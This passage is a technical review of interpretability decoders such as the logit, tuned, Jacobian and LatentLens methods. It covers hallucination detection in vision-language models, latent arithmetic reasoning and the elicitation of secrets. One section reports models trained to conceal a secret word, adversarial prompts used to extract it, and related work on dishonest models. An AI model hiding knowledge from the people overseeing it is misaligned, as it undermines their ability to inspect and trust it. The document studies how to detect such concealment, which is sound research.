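EAZY detects hallucinated objects without decoding intermediate layers. It finds the few image positions that receive the most attention from the object word, sets their input vectors to zero and generates the description again. If the object disappears from the new description, EAZY classifies it as hallucinated. With eight positions set to zero, about 80 percent of hallucinated objects disappeared, compared with roughly 10 percent of real ones.

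The difference may be partly due to size. A real object usually covers many patches, so the model can still recognise it after losing eight. The few real objects that disappeared tended to be small or near the edge of the picture, which fits this explanation and suggests that EAZY will sometimes reject small objects that are really there.

One of the paper's examples shows how a lens detector can miss a hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand as having bananas, apples and oranges, but it had no apples or oranges. Che and colleagues traced both mistakes to three image positions on a papaya, where the lens returned "apple" and "orange". After they set the vectors at those positions to zero, the new description left out both fruits and correctly mentioned kiwis. The lens seems to have decoded the vectors accurately, but the vectors misrepresented the picture. A detector that only checks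 whether "apple" is readable somewhere would not flag the apples as a hallucination. Che and colleagues add that the lens alone does not find all the positions that cause hallucinations.

### Equal attention, different words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They looked at the image regions that receive the most attention when a model writes an object word. In these regions, the lens returned the object's name if the object was real and something else if it was hallucinated.

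The amount of attention did not distinguish real from hallucinated objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the picture is highest in about layers 20–27, and the average there was nearly the same for both. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* found no significant difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B or Qwen2-VL-7B either. These results are hard to reconcile with *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, which found that real objects received more attention in layers 5–18. The two papers compared different layers, but the supplement describes the attention curves as highly similar overall, so the choice of layers may not fully explain the disagreement.

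Masking the most-attended regions revealed two kinds of hallucination. In the first, which Wang, Yang and colleagues call visual uncertainty, the model stopped naming the hallucinated object. For example, LLaVA-1.5 had mentioned a handbag while attending to folds in clothing or small patches of shadow, where the lens returned "bottle". In the second, the model still named the object and its attention moved elsewhere. When it hallucinated a microwave in a kitchen, the lens correctly returned "vent" at the attended region. The researchers attribute these cases to a contextual prior, meaning that the model treats certain objects as likely to occur together.

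The masking was not very selective, since removing the regions linked to the handbag also changed the description from one parked car to two. "Vent" does not contradict "microwave", because a kitchen can contain both. The model could have identified the vent correctly and added the microwave for some other reason.

Their detector uses attention and part-of-speech tags to pick out object nouns, then compares the words decoded at the attended regions with a set of words similar in meaning to the noun. Fragments of those words also count as matches. This test is stricter than internal confidence because the word has to be readable in the regions the model attends to, not just anywhere in the image. But it would still accept the apples at the fruit stand, where the misleading patches decoded to "apple".

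### Attributes, relations and counts

An object's name can be readable through the lens even if the lens can't be used to determine whether an answer about that object is right. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, tested this with questions from HQH, a benchmark that sorts visual hallucinations into eight types. They used 500 questions from each type except the one about which objects exist. They split each set in half, choosing layers on one half and testing on the other.

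Their measure, mean average precision, is high when the answers that deserve a high score are ranked first. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of those answers in the data, so 0.8 is no better than chance if 80% of the answers deserve a high score. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-7B. "Output" is the probability the model gave its own answer, and ContextualLens is the method that Phukan and colleagues propose.

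| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

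The lens was close to chance for attributes, comparisons and relations, both in the first model and in a second, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. The output probability, which requires no access to hidden states, did better than the lens in 12 of the 14 comparisons between the two methods.

Phukan and colleagues say these failures occur because the lens compares hidden states with the output matrix, which has the same vector for "green" whatever the question. If a model wrongly answers that a person in a green jacket has green hair, the lens finds strong support for "green" at the jacket. This can show that the colour is in the picture but not that it belongs to the hair. Answers with several tokens, such as the name on a street sign, are also a problem because no single vector in the output matrix represents the whole answer.

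ContextualLens replaces the fixed vector with the hidden states the model produced while writing the answer. It averages these over the answer's k tokens and compares the average with each patch:

confidence = max over patches j of cos( (h(t_1) + … + h(t_k)) / k , h(p_j) )

Here h(t_i) is the hidden state of an answer token at one chosen layer, and h(p_j) is the hidden state of a patch at another. By the time the model generates "green", attention has brought in information from the question, so the token's hidden state can represent green hair and not just green. This method beat the logit lens in 13 of the 14 comparisons.

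Some of ContextualLens's advantage may come from tuning, since it used layers chosen for each question type, while the logit lens score was the maximum over all layers. When the researchers chose the layers for InternLM-XComposer2 using only the other question types, most scores barely changed, but the score for text in the image fell from 0.772 to 0.744, below the logit lens's 0.769.

Counting remained difficult for ContextualLens. For a picture of several people, it scored the answer "3" at 0.891 and "2" at 0.892, and highlighted similar patches for both. A patch showing one person has little in common with a number, and the total number of people is not a property of any one patch.

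### Missing information or unused information?

The near-chance result for attributes could mean that "red" isn't readable from a patch on a red car, or that it is readable but the detector cannot connect it to the car. Veikherman and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs, each with a box around the object and human labels for its attributes.

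Their probe, VELens, uses the box to select the object's patches. For a red car, it does the following:

1. At each patch and layer, calculate the share of other colour words that rank below "red".
2. Average this share over the patches in the box, which gives one number per layer.
3. Feed the numbers from all the layers into a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to predict whether the object really is red.

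A second classifier checks for the object. It can use the rank of the object's name at the patches, but attention from the object's name to the patches worked better. The probe reports evidence for an answer only if it detects both the object and the attribute.

In LLaVA-1.6, the rank-based classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.97 for colour, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape. Internal confidence, restricted to the same boxes, reached only 0.79, 0.83 and 0.64. The rank-based scores for Qwen2.5-VL were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.87. Attribute words can therefore be read at the right patches when a study compares them with rival words and combines several layers. Li and colleagues' analysis of hidden genuine words lacks this kind of comparison. The classifiers' task was also much easier than that of the detectors in the HQH test, which were not given a box.

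Veikherman and colleagues then applied the probe to questions the models had answered wrongly. If LLaVA-1.6 answers "green" for a red traffic light, either its image positions held no evidence for "red" or the model failed to use that evidence. The probe detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

Because the probe makes mistakes, they also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and d the share of errors in which the probe detects none. Let r be the probability that the probe correctly detects nothing when the evidence is absent. The errors without detected evidence include all the correct negatives, so

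d ≥ r (1 − μ), which gives μ ≥ 1 − d / r

Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors truly lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore add noise to the object in the picture and measure n, the share of the same errors in which the probe now detects nothing. They assume that r is at least as large as n, so that μ ≥ 1 − d / n. The lower bound on μ is then 77.5 percent for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.6, d is 15.6 percent, so n must be about 69 percent. They also derive an upper bound from pictures with blurred surroundings, but it is less informative because the blurring had little effect on the probe.

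The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption about r. If r were only 30 percent, the same calculation would give LLaVA-1.6 a lower bound of 48 percent. This could happen if the probe relies on typical colours. A patch that reads as "banana" may also rank "yellow" highly, even if it holds no information about this banana's colour. Noise on the banana would weaken that cue too, so n could be larger than r. It would help to know how often the probe also detects evidence for the model's wrong answer.

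Some of the errors may not be real. The study merged detailed labels into a few options, so "off white" counts as gray and "octagonal" counts as triangular. It therefore marks a model wrong for answering "white" about an off-white wall. The probe learned from the same labels, so this could inflate the share of errors that appear to come from unused evidence.

An intervention gives the diagnosis some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every word of the prompt to the object's patches, multiplying its weight by about seven before renormalising. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12 percent of the other errors, but it also made 4.7 percent of the correct answers wrong. The probe therefore partly predicts which errors are easy to repair. However, about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence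 remained, so either more attention is not enough to make the model use the evidence or the evidence was weaker than the probe suggested.

### A word the model was trained to conceal

Training a model to hide a known word gives a more controlled test than labelled photographs, whose labels identify what is in the picture but not what the model should represent at a given moment. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a text-only Google model, to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

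With the lens, the probability of "smile" peaked at around layers 30–37 of 42 and then fell, and the model did not write the word. The peaks often came at tokens such as "a" and "the", which a noun could follow. This is a clear case of a content word that is the top candidate in earlier layers but is not chosen, even where it would have been grammatical. But the training specifically penalized saying that word, and nothing comparable happens when a model learns to describe photographs.

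The researchers had found that layer 32 often reveals the secret word. To extract the word automatically, they averaged each token's probability at that layer over the model's answer and removed the tokens that the model had written. The table shows the share of models for which at least one of ten attempts found the word.

| Method | Secret found |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% |
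| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the answer with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| Starting the answer the same way, after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |

The lens found words that simple questioning never did. However, its top-five score allows up to 50 guesses over ten attempts, while most of the other methods had ten. With one guess per attempt, the lens found the word in 16.5 percent of attempts, compared with 57.5 percent for the method of starting the model's answer for it after some hints.

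Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the guessing model's success, because a model with a hidden objective would probably not give hints about it. That is fair, but it also means the game does not show whether the lens would work on such a model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the tests to models that hide the user's gender or a constraint on their own answers. According to the post announcing that paper, prompting methods did best in two of the three settings, and methods that use internal states did best in the third. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained specifically to conceal something may not resemble models that become dishonest during ordinary training.

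### Intermediate results in latent reasoning

Arithmetic provides another kind of known answer, because each step has one correct value. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, studied a small Llama model trained with a method called CODI. Before answering, the model produces six vectors and feeds them back into itself in place of written reasoning steps, so the output contains only the answer.

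In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then every member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. The lens returned 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Over 1,000 such problems, both intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions, even when the model's final answer was wrong. At most other positions, the top tokens had low probabilities and made little sense. The answer, 24, did not appear at any of them, which fits the training, since the written solutions the model learned from left out the last step.

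The researchers then tested whether the model uses these values by replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell if they had a different one. When the fifth vector was replaced, the model also gave the answer that matched the inserted value much more often than it did with a random vector. Unlike most of the evidence from pictures, this result links a readable value to a predictable change in the answer. However, the inserted vectors contain more than the number's direction in the output matrix, so the experiment shows that the model uses the value but not that it uses the part the logit lens reads.

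The probabilities for the full set of problems also come from the last layer, where the lens performs the same computation the model uses to write a word. They therefore provide little evidence about readings from earlier layers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for complete solutions in CODI and a similar method, Coconut. They searched the ten most probable tokens at each latent position for the numbers in a correct worked solution, in the right order. They found a complete solution for 65–93 percent of the arithmetic questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and less often for those answered wrongly. A search through ten tokens at each of several positions can succeed by chance, especially when the numbers are small. As a check, they changed the numbers in a problem and tested whether the readings changed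 as expected. This confirmed a chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

In two tests of logical reasoning, the models almost always gave the same answer when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the latent vectors, so even a perfectly readable chain of steps in those vectors would not have explained the answers. The number of reasoning steps may also matter. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that such models encode the intermediate results of problems with fewer than three steps.

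### Why one-word answers are the easy case

The secrets were single tokens, and most of the intermediate results were small numbers. The lens suits both because it scores one token at a time. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues suggest that this is why it did better than their other internal method, which looks for learned features instead of tokens.

For longer names, researchers can often check only the first token. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) checks whether a model represents the connecting fact in a two-step question, such as the name of a person who links two others. The study uses the tuned lens and counts the name as present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. This method is practical for comparing many examples, but other words may share the first token, as with "diam".

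Even with a better treatment of long words, facts and plans would still be hard to read, because the lens ranks words without relating them to each other. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" could produce the same list, with "dog", "cat" and "chased" at the top. The lens failed in the same way when it produced "green" for the picture but did not show whether the word belonged to the jacket or the hair. A plan also has an order and conditions, such as "copy the file, but only if nobody is watching". A list that contains "copy", "file" and "watching" fits this plan and many harmless ones.

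The tests also relied on the researchers knowing what to look for. In the arithmetic problems, they knew the values 8 and 16 in advance and could ignore the positions that made no sense. In the Taboo game, they knew the secret was a single noun. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has neither advantage, and would have to decide which of many readable words matter before finding out whether any were right.

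## Comparisons with other decoding methods

When the logit lens produces a senseless reading, the decoder may be the cause. Newer decoders are meant to correct this by adding a step between the hidden state and the list of words, which also changes how a word in the list should be interpreted.

### A trained map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 because the logit lens barely worked on some models. On one passage, GPT-Neo-2.7B's readings made no sense before layer 21 of 32, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

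"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measures the logit lens's bias. It averages each layer's readings over many positions, does the same for the final output, and calculates the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

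One problem is that the format of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how much the entries of the hidden states vary and which vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices became less alike the further apart two layers were, even when they excluded two outlier entries that dominate from layer 4 on. The matrices often changed sharply at the final layer. This matters for any peak at the penultimate layer, because a lens that suits the final layer's format could start to decode hidden states incorrectly just one layer earlier.

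The tuned lens changes the hidden state before decoding it:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The constant b_l replaces the missing later updates, and the matrix A_l converts the layer's format into the final one, which could undo a rotation. Training starts from the ordinary logit lens and adjusts A_l and b_l to match the model's final output, while the model stays fixed. Training uses about 65 million tokens, and a machine with eight graphics processors can fit A_l and b_l for every layer of a model in under an hour.

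The tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted the model's final output much better, including on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. It also helped to detect prompts that contained an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one outlier detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens's readings and 0.61 with the logit lens's. But a baseline that measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden states were, without decoding them, also reached 1.00.

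### Does a trained map reveal information or supply it?

Suppose again that the later layers of the worked example add (−0.5, 1.5) on every input. Training would set b to (−0.5, 1.5), so the tuned lens would decode the middle state (1.5, 0.5) as "a", whereas the logit lens decodes it as "dog". "A" is the better prediction of the output, but it scores lowest of the three words on the middle state alone and ranks first only because the tuned lens adds b.

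The tuned lens uses a learned matrix, which can add information that the layer itself doesn't contain. For example, the matrix could learn to turn the direction for "France" into the one for "Paris" at a layer where the model had not yet retrieved the capital. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's own output, not the correct answer. They argue that this does not reward the lens for learning anything the model has not learned. However, the lens can still learn to do computation that the model does in later layers.

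Belrose et al. also tested the tuned lens causally. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's readings most, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This suggests that the lens doesn't rely on features that the model doesn't use. However, a lens that itself inferred "Paris" from "France" would also pass this test, because removing "France" would change the model's answer too.

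Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw such jumps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. One of their prompts requires the model to get from the planet Mars to its colour. With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens returned meaningless fragments below layer 58, but above that it returned "Mars" and then "red". "Mars" did appear in some of the tuned lens's readings, but it ranked below words that predict the output.

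In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant that the lens adds, its readings nearly matched the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions at those depths did not come from the hidden state. This strengthens the suspicion that function words settle early in Gupta and colleagues' results partly because training biased their lens toward common words, although Gupta and colleagues studied different models.

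### Comparing patches with words in context

*LatentLens*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, starts from the premise that a patch inside a language model should resemble words that the same model has already processed in context. The method works as follows:

1. Run the language model on 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and store the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per token.
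2. Take a patch's hidden state from any layer and calculate its cosine similarity with every stored vector, whichever layer that vector comes from.
3. Return the words with the most similar vectors, along with the descriptions they came from.

For an image patch on a tower, the method might return "clocks" from the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". Because it stores the phrases, it can also join "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". ContextualLens instead takes its text states from the model's own answer.

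The researchers tested 15 vision-language models. They built nine by connecting one of three language models to one of three image encoders and training only the adapter. The other six were existing models. They showed GPT-5 a picture with a box around a patch and its eight neighbours, along with the top five words from one decoder. GPT-5 counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was more loosely related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture. The table gives averages over all models and layers.

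| Decoder | What it compares the patch with | Interpretable patches |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Stored words in context | 68% |
| Input embeddings | The vectors that represent tokens before the first layer | 32% |
| Logit lens | The token vectors of the unembedding matrix | 24% |

The gap between the logit lens and LatentLens depends heavily on depth. In the nine models with new adapters, the logit lens scored below 25 percent in the lower layers. But in those based on OLMo-7B, it reached 60–80 percent at layers 24 and 30, about as high as LatentLens, which mostly stayed between 60 and 85 percent at every layer. Among the existing models, LatentLens scored 86 percent on Molmo-7B-D, 55–62 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

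How far can we trust GPT-5 as a judge? On 1,020 cases, it agreed with people 84.4 percent of the time, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51 percent. A kappa of 0.68 is respectable, and errors at this rate could hardly produce a gap of 44 points unless they strongly favoured one method. But the check was not independent, because the paper's own authors did it.

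The test is also lenient. Two other experiments in the paper show how LatentLens can score without very informative matches. After 100 training steps, when the adapter had learned almost nothing, LatentLens scored about 12 percent. When the researchers trained an adapter only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, LatentLens scored 38 percent, thanks to generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Its overall average of 68 percent is well above both of these baselines, but its scores for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B are no higher than 38 percent. LatentLens also gave the judge whole words, while the logit lens often gave it fragments. Restricting both methods to the same list of whole words would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

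The logit lens decoded one patch as "potato", while LatentLens decoded it as "couch". The patch shows the word "couch" in a picture of written text. A judge might well reject "potato" as a description of the patch, but the model probably could not have predicted "potato" without representing the word "couch".

*LatentLens* also suggests why early layers can hold visual information that the logit lens can't read. Patches that had just entered the language model were usually most similar to words from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, rather than from the input. In the models with a frozen language model, the patches then changed little. Their cosine similarity with their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, whereas for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the patches changed much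 more, and the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

A trained map did not solve the problem at image positions. The researchers fitted tuned lenses to the patches in four of their models and measured the percentage of interpretable patches:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
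| Qwen2 7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo 7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

With OLMo and CLIP, the trained maps helped in early layers but lowered the score by 31–44 points in layers 24–31. The training target probably explains much of the drop. The model never learned to make predictions at image positions, so a lens trained to reproduce its final output there may only reproduce nonsense. The training set was also small, with about 1.15 million patches compared with Belrose and colleagues' 65 million tokens.

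LatentLens adds little evidence about attributes. Colour words made up 5–6 percent of its matches in early layers and about 3 percent in later ones, while words for shape or texture made up less than 1 percent. Visual Genome's descriptions mention objects more than anything else, which may partly explain these low percentages. The researchers did not test whether the words LatentLens finds affect the model's answers.

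### Decoding through the heads that read text

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* derives its correction from the model's own weights. (OCR, or optical character recognition, means reading text in pictures.) When a model copies a word from a picture, some attention heads have to carry it from the image positions to the answer. To find these heads, the researchers put random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and applied the logit lens to each head's output. They kept the 10 percent of heads that gave the correct word the highest average probability. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average destroyed the model's ability to transcribe, but doing the same to random heads from late layers had less effect.

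The heads can do more than copy text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". That suggested a general decoder for patches. A head multiplies the vector it attends to by two learned matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream. The verbalization lens sums these products over the chosen heads before decoding:

L = Σ W_O W_V

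VerbalizationLens(h_l) = LogitLens(L h_l)

A reading therefore approximates what the chosen heads would write if they all attended to the same patch. The lens needs no training. Most of the chosen heads are in late layers, so at layer 0 the lens applies them to states that they never receive when the model runs normally. A good reading there shows that these weights can extract the information, but not that the model extracts it at that depth.

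The researchers compared the two lenses layer by layer on COCO objects whose names are single tokens, which left 56 of the 80 categories for three of the four models. For each category, they normally used 512 photographs with the object and 512 without, and recorded the highest probability of the object's name at any image position. With the logit lens, a clear gap between the two groups appeared only in late layers. With the verbalization lens, the gap appeared at every layer, including layer 0. Using all the model's heads instead of only the selected ones gave a weaker result.

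AUROC, which depends only on how the photographs rank, showed more information in the Qwen models' logit lens readings than the gap in probabilities had, because a name can have a tiny probability and still be slightly more probable when the object is there. The verbalization lens still did better, coming close to perfect separation across the layers.

This is a fairly easy test. Most photographs without an oven don't show a kitchen, so a lens could do well by recognising only the type of scene. Models tend to hallucinate objects that fit the scene, so comparing kitchens with and without ovens would be more useful for studying hallucination.

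The lens was less successful at locating objects. The researchers marked the patches where an object's name scored above a threshold and measured the overlap with the patches that really showed it:

| Decoder | Overlap, Qwen3-VL-8B | Overlap, Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.161 | 0.223 |
| Random heads | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Verbalization lens | 0.190 | 0.249 |

Perfect overlap would be 1. The logit lens comes closer here partly because this test takes each patch's highest probability over all layers, so its failures in early layers matter less. The researchers suggest that register tokens may be one reason all the scores are low.

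They also repeated the GPT-5 test on 100 COCO photographs, using one patch from each. The verbalization lens scored about the same as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens had done poorly before.

Another experiment gives evidence on whether the model uses these directions. For a word with output vector u, the researchers used an approximate inverse of L to find the direction v that the heads would turn into u. At every image position and layer, they removed the state's component along the old object's v and added a multiple of the removed amount along the new object's v. After such an edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish", so the edit apparently left the ant's colour unchanged.

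On 256 photographs, these edits replaced objects more effectively than edits along the output matrix's vectors, which are the directions the logit lens reads. So at image positions, the logit lens's direction for "ant" seems to be a poor guide to the direction that affects the caption. The edits worked best when the new object's component was several times as strong as the old one's, so they show that the model responds to these directions, but not how much it normally depends on them.

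### Averaging the effects on later words

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, is based on cause and effect. A small change to one hidden state changes the final states at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each entry of a final state changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier state. They calculate these matrices for 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, then average them over the samples, the starting positions t and the positions t′ from t onward:

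J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U N(J_l h_l))

This is the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. Averaging mostly removes effects that occur only in particular contexts. If a direction makes "red" more likely in most samples, the average keeps that effect, but almost none of it remains if it occurs in only one sample out of a thousand. A word's high rank therefore means that the hidden state tends to make that word more likely, now or later, across many contexts.

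Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term. If the later layers of the worked example add (−0.5, 1.5) on every input, any change to the middle state carries over unaltered to the final state, so J is the identity and the reading stays "dog". Suppose instead that the later layers add (−y, 3y) to a state (x, y). They still add (−0.5, 1.5) to the middle state (1.5, 0.5), but J now has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 4). Applied to the middle state, J gives (1, 2), which reads as "a". The Jacobian lens therefore includes what the later layers add when it depends on the state, but leaves out a fixed boost to common words.

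Gurnee and colleagues usually measure effects on the penultimate layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suggest this may be because the last layer specialises in calibrating the next-word prediction and contains less meaning. This agrees with the idea behind early excitation, but they did not measure the ranks of content words.

One comparison of the lenses used six types of text prompt in which the model has to work out a known word that is neither in the prompt nor about to be the output. The Jacobian lens ranked these words highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a new line. A Jacobian lens averaged over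 only ten samples still beat the other two lenses.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was greatest at about 38–58 percent of the model's depth. In later layers, the two lenses' readings became increasingly similar, and in the first third of the model neither produced much that made sense. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the model's next word. The researchers regard this as an advantage because the lens shows more than the coming output.

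In the two-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction. The Jacobian lens chooses directions by their effect on outputs, which partly explains the difference. Swapping one word's direction for another's is a more specific test, because a successful swap should produce a particular new answer. These swaps also worked more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two lenses.

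*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, discusses several of the swaps. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In a larger test, swaps such as "France" for "China" produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The directions therefore affect the answer but only partly control it.

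In one of the swaps, Claude was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language. It named García Márquez, but when "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its intermediate layers, it named Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, Claude carried on in Spanish despite the same swap, so it must have used information about the language that did not pass through the readable direction. Similarly, when Claude had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, "past" did not appear in the readings, though the predicted word had the correct tense. It did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place.

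*J-Space* also compares both lenses on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22–24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This shows that the Jacobian lens can work on a model from outside Anthropic, but a single prompt can't show how often it beats the logit lens. The article adds that the Jacobian lens can miss anything the model represents in a form it is not ready to put into words.

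The Jacobian lens still scores single tokens, so words that span several tokens remain a problem. To partly solve this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and averaged the model's hidden states just before the word. After correcting for what the states have in common, they used each average as the direction for a whole word. In one transcript, this method returned "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens returned only "black". They warn that the method shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

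The Jacobian lens could be useful for captions because it includes effects on later words. For example, a hidden state may make "sofa" more likely later in the caption, even at a step where "sofa" wouldn't fit as the next word. Using this lens to repeat Li and colleagues' analysis of visible but unmentioned objects would therefore make such steps less of a problem. However, Gurnee and colleagues made their comparisons on text, and even the face in one of their examples was drawn with typed characters, so the lens's advantage may not carry over to image positions.

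### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it can name | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Only the model | Single tokens | Often misreads early layers; at a patch, may return a likely next word instead of a description |
| Tuned lens | About 65 million tokens of text and a short training run | Single tokens | Can skip intermediate steps and return the eventual output; did not help overall at image patches |
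| LatentLens | Stored hidden states, from about 250 megabytes to 26 gigabytes | Words and phrases from the stored text | Always returns the nearest match, even a poor one; depends on the choice of text; weak on some larger models |
| Verbalization lens | Pictures of known words, to select the heads | Single tokens | Locates objects poorly; applies late heads to early states that they never normally receive |
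| Jacobian lens | Gradients from 10 to 1,000 text samples | Single tokens, or longer words with an extension | Noisy in the first third of the model; misses information that the model uses without being ready to put it into words |
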